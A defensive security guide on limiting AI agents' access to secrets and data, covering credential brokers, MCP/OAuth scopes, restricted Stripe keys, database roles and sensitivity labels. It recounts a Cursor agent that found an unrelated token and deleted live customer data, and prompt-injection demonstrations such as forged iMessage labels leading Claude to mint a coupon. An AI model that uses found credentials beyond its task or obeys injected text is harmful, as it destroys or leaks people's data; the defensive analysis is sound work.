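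Expiry also doesn't prevent fast mistakes. Dodds describes a coding agent in Cursor that was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, in April 2026. The agent ran into a credential error and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it allowed any operation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed about three months of live customer data, which Railway later restored from its own disaster backups. A token that lasted only fifteen minutes would have allowed the same deletion if it was still valid when the agent found it.

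A credential broker is a service that holds secrets and adds them to approved requests, so the model never sees them. When the agent lists its environment, it finds at most a placeholder or a credential for connecting to the broker. In Dodds's product, for example, the agent writes a placeholder where the key should go, and a gateway fills in the real key as the request leaves. He says the real key never appears in the agent's context, logs or tool output.

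These four choices can be combined. A sensible setup for the support agent is a broker that keeps the payment key in a vault and uses short-lived tokens wherever the service offers them. A static key in the environment is hard to justify for anything beyond a test account with fake customers.

### A refund through a broker

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to refund $40 to a customer. The company keeps its payment key in a broker and requires a person to approve every refund. The request then goes through these steps.

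| Step | What the model sees | What the broker sees | What the payment service sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee asks for the refund | The request and the description of the refund tool | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. The model writes a tool call | The payment number, the amount and a placeholder for the key | The same call, with the identity of the agent and employee | Nothing |
| 3. The broker checks its rules and asks a person to approve | Nothing new | The rules, the destination and the person's answer | Nothing |
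| 4. The broker replaces the placeholder and sends the request | Nothing new | The real key and the complete request | The key, the payment number and the amount |
| 5. The payment service checks the key and makes the refund | Nothing new | The service's response | Its own payment records |
| 6. The broker removes any copy of the key and returns the response | The refund's status and any customer details in the response | The response before and after cleaning | Nothing new |

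The destination check in step 3 is essential because without it, an injected instruction could lead the agent to put the placeholder in a request to an attacker's server, and the broker would add the real key and send it there. Dodds's gateway fills in a placeholder only when the request is going to an address the user has approved. The cleaning in step 6 is needed because a badly designed service might repeat part of a request, including the key, in an error message.

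The broker also has to know which agent is calling. The support agent identifies itself with its own credential, which the model may be able to read. The company should make this credential short-lived and accept it only from the machine where the agent runs. Otherwise, a thief who copied it could send requests through the broker from anywhere, without needing the payment key.

A remote connector may already do much of this, because its operator stores the customer's token and adds it to each call. The main difference is that the operator then holds the secret, whereas a company that runs its own broker shares the payment key only with the payment service. A company that uses the operator's connector also depends on the operator's security and usually has less control over the rules in step 3.

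### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker keeps the key secret, but the agent can still use it through the broker. If a customer's note on a payment contains an injected instruction to refund a different account, the model can follow it and write a valid call. The broker adds the key because the request is of a permitted type and comes from an authorized agent. Unless the broker's rules or the person approving the refund stops it, the payment service pays out, even though the attacker never learns the key.

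In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) compares agents to employees who misuse their position. Two US government agencies, CISA and NIST, and the security organisation CERT define insider threat by a person's access, not their intentions. An agent with brokered access to payments fits those definitions even though it doesn't hold a key. The key's permissions therefore matter as much to the company as where the key is kept.

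The broker doesn't protect the data it returns either. It can recognise its own payment key in a response, but it has to pass on the customer's name and address for the model to answer questions about them. A response may also contain other people's secrets. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent copied access tokens from records in the database. A broker holding the database password would have protected that password, but it would still have returned the tokens with the query results.

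Old keys can also let an agent bypass the broker. The agent in the PocketOS case went looking for a token because its normal route had failed, and it would have found the same file even if the company had already installed a broker. Moving keys into a broker therefore includes finding and cancelling the earlier copies. This is probably the longest part of the job, since GitGuardian found an average of eight copies of each working secret on the machines it examined.

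The broker's other weakness is that it collects many secrets in one place. The best-known example of the harm this can cause is from August 2025, when attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat assistant owned by Salesloft, to read data in the Salesforce accounts that customers had connected to it. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organisations might be affected. Customers had authorised these connections, so the tokens were valid, and the attackers didn't need to break into Salesforce or trick anyone at the customers' companies.

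The attackers then searched those records for more credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Salesforce support cases often contain whatever customers pasted in while asking for help. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20. Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference, because a thief with the refresh tokens could get new ones.

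Hosting services for connectors carry the same risk. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry that also runs MCP servers for its users. A mistake in how Smithery built the servers exposed an internal token with far too many permissions. An attacker could have used the token to run code on all 3,000-plus hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers.

A similar breach in 2026 began at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. On October 6, Fireworks found that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the effects at three customers, including Notion and Uber. At Notion, which makes workplace software, the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant. At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that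 Uber had built for Fireworks.

Cursor suffered the longest chain of thefts. Cursor confirms in *An update on our recent security incident* that the attacker started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. According to David, the key gave access to stored records of coding agents' sessions, and some of those records still contained credentials. The attacker used them to get further into Cursor's systems and finally placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor users get add-ons. A broker could have kept some of those credentials out of the agents' sessions, but it would not have protected the key that Cursor gave to Fireworks.

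A company can limit the damage from such a theft before it happens. David recommends restricting what each supplier's key can do and which networks it works from, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practising how to cut a supplier off quickly. The same precautions suit a broker. For example, the support agent's payment key could work only from the broker's network address, so a thief who copied it would also need to control the broker's network. Using separate brokers for payments and code would keep one break-in from exposing both. Alarms alone are not enough because they can miss an attacker who uses valid credentials, as Uber's did.

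## Limiting what each connection may do

A broker can't stop an injected instruction from using any permission a key has, so the company also has to limit the permissions of each key and token. It should set these limits on the platform, such as the payment service or database, wherever it can, because the platform will refuse a forbidden request even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

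### How OAuth delegates access

Suppose an engineer uses OAuth to connect the support agent to the company's code host. The application opens the code host's authorization page in the engineer's browser and requests scopes, such as permission to read issues. The engineer signs in and agrees. The authorization server returns a temporary code, and the application exchanges the code for an access token.

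The connector checks the token's scopes on every request. A scope limits the kind of action, but the resources it covers usually depend on the engineer's own access rights. If the engineer can open forty repositories, a general scope for reading code may cover all forty.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the application to create a secret before the exchange and present it with the temporary code when requesting the token. A thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.

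### What the protocol requires

Authorization is optional in the July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol recommends its OAuth rules for servers that applications reach over HTTP. Servers running on the user's own computer should instead take their credentials from the environment, where an agent that runs commands may be able to read them. A company should check which kind of server it uses before relying on the rules below.

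When a server supports authorization, each token should work with that server only. The application names the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. A token for the support agent's chat connector should therefore fail at the payment connector. This works only if the authorization server records each token's intended recipient, and not all of them do. The company can check by sending one connector's token to another in a test environment, which should produce an error.

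The protocol also forbids a connector from forwarding the application's token to another service. If the chat connector needs to look something up in the payment service, it must get a separate token from the payment service's authorization server. Otherwise the payment service would be accepting a token meant for the chat connector, and could not distinguish the connector's requests from the application's.

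Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July version as turning the lessons of earlier token mix-ups into mandatory requirements. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* approves of the changes but notes that they concern how an application proves itself to a server, and that the deployer must still decide whether to allow each request. Tigera sells security software, but the confused deputy problem shows why checking each request matters.

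### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem occurs when someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. In MCP, the problem can affect a proxy, a connector that passes requests from many applications to another service.

Suppose the example company reaches its payment service through a proxy. The proxy is registered with the payment service as a single application with one fixed ID, and an employee approved it last month. An attacker registers a new application with the proxy and gets the employee to open a link that starts another authorization. Because the employee has already approved the proxy, the payment service may skip the consent page. The proxy then sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's application, which can exchange it for a token.

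The employee approved the proxy but not the attacker's application. The protocol therefore requires such a proxy to ask the user to approve each newly registered application before the proxy contacts the other service.

An agent that follows an injected instruction is also a confused deputy. The consent rule doesn't help here because the attacker doesn't need a token. The agent already has a valid one, and the request is within the token's scopes. The company can reduce the damage only by giving the agent less authority or checking individual requests.

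### Why permissions accumulate

An application can start with few scopes and ask for more when a task needs them, which MCP calls step-up authorization. If the token doesn't cover a request, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes. The application then adds these to the scopes it requested before, asks the user to authorize the whole set, and tries again. With invented scope names, a week of support work might go like this:

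| Day | Task | Newly needed scope | Scopes in the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Look up a payment | `payments:read` | `payments:read` |
| Tuesday | Make a refund | `refunds:write` | `payments:read`, `refunds:write` |
| Thursday | Correct an address | `customers:write` | `payments:read`, `refunds:write`, `customers:write` |

On Friday, the agent only has to look up another payment, but an instruction injected into the payment's notes could now make it change customer records. Each request for more access was reasonable when the employee approved it.

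Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, links keeping old scopes to long tasks that need extra privileges along the way. If the old scopes were dropped, Tuesday's new token might allow refunds but no longer allow payment lookups, and the employee would have to approve the same access repeatedly. However, the procedure has no step for removing a scope once the task is over.

Someone therefore has to reset the connection. Revoking the token may not be enough, because the application can store the list of scopes it requested and request them all again. The safest reset is to remove the connection from the application, revoke its access at the service, and authorize it again with only the original short list of scopes.

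Stripe ends every OAuth session 14 days after the user first authorized it, even if the application has renewed its token since. The user then has to authorize the application again, but can approve the same long list of permissions. Administrators also need to revoke sessions in the right environment, because revoking access to a Stripe sandbox (a test account without real money) doesn't revoke access to the live account.

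Frequent resets take up staff time and may get staff into the habit of approving consent pages without reading them. A separate connection may work better for a powerful task that comes up rarely. The support agent could use one connection to look up payments and another, in a separate session, to issue refunds.

### Chat channels and code repositories

The support agent should have its own account in the team chat, with access only to the support channels. If it used an employee's account, it could search everything that employee can read, including the channel where an engineer once posted the database password. The restriction means the agent will miss useful answers in engineering channels, so someone has to copy them into a support channel or a help article.

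A setting that limits which channels an agent can reach may not cover private conversations. In ChatGPT's connector for Microsoft Teams, for example, an administrator can allow or block whole teams and the channels they own. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, these rules don't block ordinary one-to-one, group or meeting chats. After restricting the channels, the company should test whether the agent can still find a direct message.

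On the code host, the agent needs a read-only token for the code and issues of one repository. With such a token, the agent in the GitHub case could not have opened the user's private repositories. But when a customer's problem involves code in two repositories, the agent can investigate only one of them, and an engineer has to do the rest or create another token, which the company must then store and renew.

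### The database role

A database role is an account with its own permissions. The support agent's role should be able to read only the few tables it needs and write to none. Row-level rules can further limit which rows the role can see. For example, a rule could allow access only to rows whose customer number matches the one on the current ticket. If an injected instruction then led the agent to request every customer's address, the database would return only the current customer's address.

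The application has to take the customer number from the ticket and pass it to the database separately. If the model supplied the number, an injected instruction could change it.

These rules protect nothing if the agent uses a role that is exempt from them. According to the account Willison quotes, the agent in the Supabase demonstration could copy access tokens out of the database because it used such a role, `service_role`.

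Supabase disputed part of this, replying that MCP doesn't bypass row-level rules, which "remain fully enforced", but it acknowledged that the connector had operated with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database was enforcing its rules, and those rules exempted the role General Analysis had used.

Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent to production data (the live records of real customers) and to use a development database or anonymised copies instead.

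That advice suits a developer building an application in Cursor, but the support agent can't follow it because it has to answer questions about real orders. For this agent, the role's permissions are the main protection. In the demonstration, a role without access to the token table would have kept the agent from reading the tokens, and a role without write access would have kept it from posting them in the ticket.

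The company should enforce the read-only limit in the database, since a connector's own limit can fail. Anthropic's reference connector for the Postgres database was supposed to be read-only, but Datadog Security Labs found a flaw that allowed arbitrary database commands. Anthropic has since archived the connector. Supabase's current connector has a read-only mode that runs queries as a read-only database user and turns off tools that change projects. A read-only user may still be able to see every customer's rows, so the company has to check the row-level rules separately.

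Row-level rules also limit legitimate work. An employee who asks which customers last night's outage affected will get an answer about only one customer, so the company needs a separate report for such questions. The rules need upkeep too, because a new table in Postgres has no row-level rules until someone turns them on.

### The payment key

Stripe's ordinary secret key can do anything in an account. A restricted key has a separate setting of None, Read or Write for each kind of record, and Stripe's *Restricted API keys* gives None as the default. The support agent needs Read for customers and payments and Write for refunds, so the company can leave everything else at None, including payouts, coupons and the webhook endpoints that could send payment details to an attacker.

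A July 2025 demonstration by General Analysis showed why coupons belong on that list. Its researchers connected Claude's desktop application to iMessage and, with a full secret key, to a Stripe account. According to *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, a later account, they first texted the business a plain request for a $50,000 coupon. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the request as unusual and asked the owner to confirm it.

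The researchers then sent a text that imitated the labels the iMessage connector uses to mark who wrote each message. Claude mistook the single text for a conversation in which the owner had already approved the coupon, so it created the coupon.

When rhavaeis posted *Claude Jailbroken to Mint Unlimited Stripe Coupons* on the forum Hacker News, several commenters objected that General Analysis had invented the scenario, given the model full access to Stripe and then advertised its own security product. One quoted the company's advice never to confirm high-risk tools automatically, which suggests the demonstration relied on automatic approval. In reply, rhavaeis argued that the choice of Stripe did not matter, because an attacker who can forge the owner's messages can call any tool the owner has connected.

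A restricted key would have prevented this loss, as the critics say. With the coupon permission set to None, Stripe would have refused the request however convincing the forged conversation was. But rhavaeis is also right that the key wouldn't have made the model harder to fool, and the same message could have led it to misuse a permission it did need. Another commenter imagined a support agent that gives coupons to customers who have had trouble. Someone suggested treating such an agent like a member of staff, with a maximum amount and a way to handle larger requests.

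Stripe's None, Read and Write settings don't include a maximum amount. The company in the running example can set one in its broker, which could refuse any refund above $100 and limit the daily total. The company should also limit the number of refunds per customer, or an injected instruction could split a large refund into several small ones. A person then has to handle the larger refunds, and an attacker can still steal up to the daily total.

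Under Stripe's published schedule, its connector stops accepting full-access keys from December 2026 and requires OAuth or a restricted key that the account's owner has marked for an agent. Stripe's *API keys* explains that approval rules apply automatically to these agent keys and by default cover actions such as refunds, payouts and changes to account settings. For agents that connect through OAuth, Stripe doesn't mark creating coupons as an action that needs human confirmation, but an account can add its own rules.

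Andrew Bullen, an engineer at Stripe, cited the General Analysis case in a March 2026 talk about protecting the company's agents. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (2026), a summary of a talk from that April, describes Stripe's approach as containment. Stripe assumes that an injection may succeed, so it controls where its agents can send data and asks people to confirm some actions.

Finding the right permissions takes testing. Stripe recommends creating the key in a sandbox, running every task that will use it, and reading the request log to see which permissions the tasks needed. But a task nobody thought to test, such as handling a rare kind of dispute, will fail in real use until someone edits the key. Stripe also recommends a separate key for each service.

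### When a connector changes after approval

All these settings are based on the connector as it was when someone approved it, but connectors can change later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors changed in six weeks, and breaks down the changes by kind. The last column of the table below covers whether a rule that blocks newly added tools would have stopped each kind.

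| Change | Number | Would blocking new tools stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 | Yes |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 | No |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 | No |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 | No |
| New OAuth scopes | 86 | No, though users may have to consent again |
| Connectors that switched to different server addresses | 50 | No |
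| Read-only connectors that gained tools for making changes | 21 | Yes |

Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could change something rose from three to ten, and OpenAI classed four as destructive, meaning they can delete or overwrite data. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, adding the ability to invite people and edit or delete messages. If the support agent used a Slack connector that had been approved for reading and posting, the agent could now invite an outsider into an internal channel.

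A change to a connector can affect what the model does even if it adds no tool. Aleph's connector, for example, began instructing agents to send feedback whenever one of its tools gave a poor result. PromptArmor warns that this feedback could contain the data the user was working on.

PromptArmor counted changes but did not measure harm. Most of the rewritten descriptions may be simple improvements, and fewer than 1% of the connectors went from read-only to making changes. The scope figures may also overstate how much access grew. PromptArmor recorded no scopes for Dropbox at the start, when the connector already had three tools that could change data, so some of the eight "new" scopes may describe access it already had.

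Even so, the table shows why a company needs more than a block on new tools. Rewritten descriptions and changed inputs together account for 1,791 changes, slightly more than the number of new tools, and they affect tools that a reviewer may already have approved. A workable procedure has three parts:

1. Record each approved connector's tools, descriptions, inputs, scopes, instructions and server address, with the date.
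2. Block new tools by default, including those that only read, because a search query can carry private data out.
3. Compare the connector with the record regularly, and have a person review the differences before updating it.

A company that runs its own agent application can make the comparison at the start of each session and withhold any tool that no longer matches. A company that uses a commercial assistant may have to export the tool list and compare it on a schedule. A tool description rewritten between comparisons can affect the agent without anyone noticing.

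The reviewer can't give every change the same attention. PromptArmor counted 122 changes to Slack's connectors and 97 to GitHub's in the six weeks, or more than two a day for each. The reviewer can glance at a spelling correction and keep careful review for new scopes, new inputs and tools that can send or delete something. Blocking by default also means that if an operator replaces an old tool with a new one, the agent loses that function until the reviewer approves the replacement.

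### Administrator settings in Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365

A company can enforce more of this procedure with some assistants than with others. The table draws on OpenAI's current documentation, Anthropic's documentation on roles, and the settings PromptArmor lists for Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

| Setting | Claude | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
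|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use a connector | Roles on the Enterprise plan | Roles on the Enterprise and Edu plans | All users, or chosen users during a staged rollout |
| What a connector can do | Each tool is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked | Separate choices for read and write actions, where the app supports them | Each source is on or off |
| What happens to new tools | No separate setting listed | Allow all, allow only those that read, or block all | No separate setting listed |

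ChatGPT is the only one of the three with a listed setting that carries out step 2 directly. The administrator should choose "Disable new actions", which doesn't affect actions already in use. Some apps don't offer this setting, so the company can only turn the whole app on or off. New Enterprise workspaces now start with a selected set of apps enabled, so an administrator can't assume that every app is off.

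In Claude, an administrator can block one of a connector's existing tools and leave the rest available. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can narrow the organisation's tool policy for a particular role but not widen it, so a mistake in one team's role can't give that team a tool the organisation has blocked.

Companies can also manage sign-in to Claude's connectors through their identity provider, the service that handles staff accounts. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* explains that administrators can choose which permissions Claude may request and can keep personal accounts out of work connectors. When an employee leaves, removing their staff account also ends their connector access. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* introduced the feature as a beta for Team and Enterprise plans.

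In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the listed settings control whether users can reach a source but not which actions the assistant can take there. A company would have to set finer limits in the source itself, for example by correcting who can open each SharePoint site.

ChatGPT's connectors for Microsoft services also need permissions from a Microsoft administrator, and these apply to the whole organisation. Microsoft's confirmation page has no checkbox for each permission, so the administrator must accept or cancel the entire request. To leave out a required permission, someone first has to turn off every ChatGPT action that depends on it, including actions in other Microsoft apps.

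An administrator can also misread a setting. In ChatGPT, an empty list of allowed Google shared drives blocks every shared drive, but an empty list of permitted account domains allows every domain, and clearing the lists for Microsoft Teams removes their restrictions. Staff can also build ChatGPT Workspace Agents for particular jobs, and whoever builds an agent sets its separate controls for actions and approvals. If the company built its support agent this way, it would have to review those controls separately. OpenAI advises administrators to test every change by requesting one item that the policy should allow and one that it should block.

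## Labelling sensitive content when the platform does not

Permissions usually apply to whole tables, channels or kinds of record. An agent with permission to read a support ticket can read everything in it, including a bank account number the customer typed into the message. To treat that number differently from the rest of the ticket, the company needs a label on it. A label records how sensitive a piece of data is or how far its source can be trusted. Many platforms don't supply labels, and MCP has no standard label that a connector could pass on.

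### The four hints in MCP

In the Model Context Protocol, a connector can attach four yes-or-no hints about behaviour to each of its tools. The hints date from the March 2025 version, and the July 2026 version keeps all four.

| Hint | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data | Yes |
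| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes |

The protocol's defaults treat a tool without hints as the worst case, but applications use the hints differently. According to Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, a post on a blog that promotes a security proxy for MCP, VS Code's Copilot asks the user before calling any tool not marked read-only. Claude Code uses the same hint to decide which calls can run at the same time. Many applications don't apply the worst-case defaults.

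None of the hints indicates how sensitive a tool's output is. A tool that reads salaries and one that reads the canteen menu could both be read-only and closed to outside parties, so their hints would be identical. `openWorldHint` comes closest to describing a leak, but Dumbris points out that it merges the risk of taking in untrusted text with the risk of sending data out.

A connector can attach notes to the content it returns, but the standard notes cover only the intended audience, the priority and the date of the last change. Some responses are marked "public" or "private" for caching. This mark controls whether a stored copy may be reused for another user, so a company shouldn't treat it as a sensitivity label.

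### The dispute over untrustworthy hints

An untrusted server can misstate any hint, for example by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. This problem divided reviewers of the original proposal, according to a March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the hints would be very useful if applications could trust them, but wondered what applications would do with hints they couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

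The maintainers compromised by calling everything a hint, telling applications to distrust hints unless they trust the server, and letting each application decide how much weight to give them. They recommend network controls or isolation for anyone who needs a guarantee.

A false "read-only" label can remove a confirmation step, while a false "sensitive" label only adds one. A company can therefore let a connector's labels make its own labels stricter but never looser, unless it runs the connector itself. If the company already treats customer records as confidential, a dishonest connector operator gains nothing by leaving the "sensitive" label off them. However, a careless operator who marks everything as sensitive can stop ordinary work.

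### Proposals for sensitivity and secret labels

Changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) go through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", after running into gaps when they used MCP in production. According to Morrow's November 2025 summary, posted in the discussion of the related *SEP-1862*, the proposal would let a server mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. Requests could carry these marks onward, and each item in a list of search results could have its own mark. Within a session, sensitivity could rise but never fall.

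The marks would be more useful if they distinguished kinds of data. A prototype by kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, has separate classes for health data, personal data, financial data and credentials. Its examples include a clinic's server with eight annotated tools.

SEP-1560 proposes a `secretHint`, which, judging by its name, would mark secrets specifically. In March 2026 the maintainers listed it as a proposal, while SEP-1913 was already a draft. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, a draft has a sponsor and is in informal review. A proposal that finds no sponsor within six months becomes dormant, though someone can revive it later.

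Neither SEP-1913 nor SEP-1560 has become part of the Model Context Protocol. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, the April 2026 founding document of one of the protocol's discussion groups, lists SEP-1913 as a draft and omits SEP-1560 from its list of active proposals. It also treats labelling results as an open question. On October 28, 2026, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals contained neither. In late November, the protocol's security group still described SEP-1913 as a matter for two discussion groups.

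If accepted, the proposal would give applications a common format for labels, but whoever runs the server would still supply them. A payment service can't tell which of its customers' records a particular company considers most sensitive, so the company would still have to decide that itself.

### Two separate scales

The company should record confidentiality and trustworthiness separately. Confidentiality describes how much harm a leak could do and who may see the data. Trustworthiness, which security engineers call integrity, describes who could have written the data and so how far an agent may rely on it. With a single scale, the company would have to decide whether to rate a customer's complaint about an illness "high" because it is private or "low" because a stranger wrote it.

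GitHub's connector can already label results on two such scales, each with two levels. *Package ifc*, the documentation for its labelling code, has examples of every combination:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Branch names in a public repository | Issues on a public repository |
| **Private** | Lists of collaborators | Security alerts |

A list of collaborators is private even when the repository is public, because only people who can change the repository can see the list. Security alerts are untrusted because they can quote an attacker's code, and private because they can contain a leaked secret.

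According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, customers have to turn these labels on. MCP messages carry them in a general-purpose field called `_meta`, and they have an effect only in applications that read them. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot reads them experimentally, for selected tools from GitHub's own connector.

GitHub's projects also differ in how they label content in private repositories. The connector's labelling code treats files there as trusted but issues as untrusted. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a separate system for automated agents that gives every item in a private repository the "approved" level. The connector's approach is safer for the support agent, because staff may copy a customer's complaint containing an injected instruction into a private issue.

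Two levels of confidentiality are too few for most companies, since a salary and a canteen menu would both be "private". The company in the running example could use these levels:

| Confidentiality | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| Public: anyone may see it | Outside: someone outside the company could have written it |
| Internal: a leak would do little harm | Staff: an employee wrote it |
| Confidential: a leak would harm a customer or the company | Verified: a second employee approved it, or a system produced it without outside text |
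| Restricted: a leak would do serious harm | |

Each item also needs a list of permitted readers. One customer's order and another's are both Confidential, but neither customer may see the other's.

### Assigning the labels

The company can start by giving each source a default label without reading its content. Microsoft suggests inferring these labels cautiously by treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a sign-in as private, and by assuming that anything in a tool's arguments may reappear in its result. Someone who knows the sources then corrects these labels and adds exceptions.

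| Source | Default label | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal chat channels | Internal, Staff | Personnel and outage channels are Restricted |
| Chat channels shared with customers | Confidential, Outside | None |
| Payment service | Confidential, Outside | Card and bank details are Restricted |
| Customer database | Confidential, Outside | The field for medical needs is Restricted |
| Private repositories | Internal, Outside | Merged code is Verified; configuration folders are Restricted |
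| Public repositories | Public, Outside | Unpublished security reports are Restricted |

Most exceptions are stricter than the default and need little justification, but an exception that raises trust needs more care. For example, the payment service is Outside by default because its data includes customers' notes. If the connector returns the amount and time in separate fields that the service fills in itself, the company can label those fields Verified, but only after checking that no customer text can get into them.

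Some platforms already label part of their data. HubSpot's *Access and manage sensitive data (BETA)* describes properties that the sales platform marks as sensitive and protects with separate scopes. A company that uses HubSpot can copy those marks into its own list. The right label can depend on an item's status as well as its folder. For example, GitHub's labelling code marks a list of releases from a public repository as private if any of them is an unpublished draft.

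Defaults and named fields can't catch a bank account number in the middle of a complaint. An automatic detector can search free text for sensitive data and make the text's label stricter when it finds any. It should never loosen a label, because finding no match doesn't prove that the text is harmless.

Each source also needs a named owner, such as the head of finance for payment records, to settle doubtful cases. If a support worker asks whether refund reasons are Restricted, the stricter label applies until the owner answers. Without a named owner, this temporary label tends to become permanent. The owner should make each answer a rule for that field so that nobody has to ask again.

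The application should store all these labels outside the text that the model reads and writes. Otherwise a customer could type "label: public" into a ticket. The forged iMessage conversation fooled Claude because it had to judge the sender labels from the text.

### How labels combine

A text that an agent writes from several inputs takes the strictest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. Only people who may read every input may read the result. If each input *i* has confidentiality *cᵢ*, trust *tᵢ* and a set of readers *Rᵢ*, the output has

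*c* = max(*cᵢ*),  *t* = min(*tᵢ*),  *R* = *R₁* ∩ *R₂* ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*.

Suppose a customer reports that the company charged them $40 twice. The agent reads the ticket, finds two charges in the payment record, and opens the source file that handles payments. It finds that the code charges the card again if the first attempt takes too long, and writes a summary.

| Item | Confidentiality | Trustworthiness | Permitted readers |
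|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | Confidential | Outside | The customer, support, engineering |
| Payment record, with card details | Restricted | Verified | The customer, support, finance |
| Source file | Internal | Verified | All staff |
| **Summary** | **Restricted** | **Outside** | **Support** |

The summary's label differs from the labels of all its inputs. The summary gets its confidentiality level from the payment record and its trust level from the ticket. The customer may read the ticket and the payment record but not the summary, because it also draws on the company's code. Engineers can't read the summary either, because they aren't allowed to read the payment record.

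The rule can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the agent could have answered him.

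The summary of the double charge is Restricted even if it never mentions the card. The application can track what entered the model's context but can't reliably determine which parts influenced the answer, so it has to label the answer as if all of them did.

For the same reason, GitHub's connector gives a whole list of search results one label. *Package ifc* argues that the agent can copy any result anywhere once they are all in its context, and that separate labels would encourage an application to release a "public" item that arrived alongside private data. SEP-1913 proposes separate labels instead. Both positions are reasonable, because separate labels are useful when an application can keep the private items away from the model and pass on only the rest. An application that puts the whole list into one context should use the single label.

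### How everything becomes restricted

A combined label can only get stricter, so more content becomes Restricted over time. Suppose 5% of the items the support agent can read are Restricted, and a session reads 20 items at random. The chance of avoiding every Restricted item is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so 64% of sessions end up Restricted. If the agent saves a summary of each session to the company wiki, 64% of those pages are Restricted too. A later session that reads two of them has an 87% chance of becoming Restricted from those pages alone.

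Agents in real sessions don't read at random, so the figures are only illustrative, but the trend is the same whenever agents read what other agents have written. Trust falls even faster, because almost every support session begins with a customer's ticket, so almost everything the support agent writes is labelled Outside from the start.

A label that applies to everything no longer helps anyone decide what to protect. Staff either stop using the agent or learn to approve every exception. The company can slow the spread of high labels by having the agent read less. In the double-charge case, the agent needed the amounts and times but not the card details. Without the card details, the payment record and the summary would both have been Confidential. Starting a new session for each ticket also keeps one customer's data from raising the label on the next customer's answer.

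### What a controlled downgrade requires

Some text still has to be released despite its label, because the customer is waiting for an answer and the engineers need to hear about the fault. A controlled downgrade is a decision to release a particular text to a particular recipient despite its label. The person who approves it needs authority over every source the recipient isn't entitled to see. The owner of the code therefore approves the reply to the customer, and the owner of the payment records approves a bug report to engineering.

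The approver should see the exact words and the recipient, and the approval should cover only those, so the agent has to ask again if it changes a sentence. The application should record who approved the release and why, and the original summary should keep its label. A fixed form makes approval easier, because a reply containing only the two charges, their dates and the refund leaves little room for anything else to leak.

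An injected instruction must not be able to cause a downgrade. Microsoft's sample rule for messages to Teams channels shows one way to prevent this. If the agent has read only trusted text, the rule allows the message automatically. If the agent has read untrusted text, the rule allows the message automatically only when every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the application asks a person and lists the members who would gain access.

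That last part of the rule is too lenient for a company that also worries about accidents, because a model that has read nothing hostile can still choose the wrong channel. The company should require approval for Confidential and Restricted text in both cases. This would add few interruptions for the support agent, which has nearly always read a customer's ticket and so already needs approval.

Raising a text's trust level needs the same care, since it also removes a protection. GitHub Next's system has five levels, from "blocked" to "merged". Maintainers can promote an outsider's issue to "approved" by adding a chosen tag or, if the project allows it, an emoji such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Disapproval from a maintainer overrides approval, and nothing can promote a blocked user's text.

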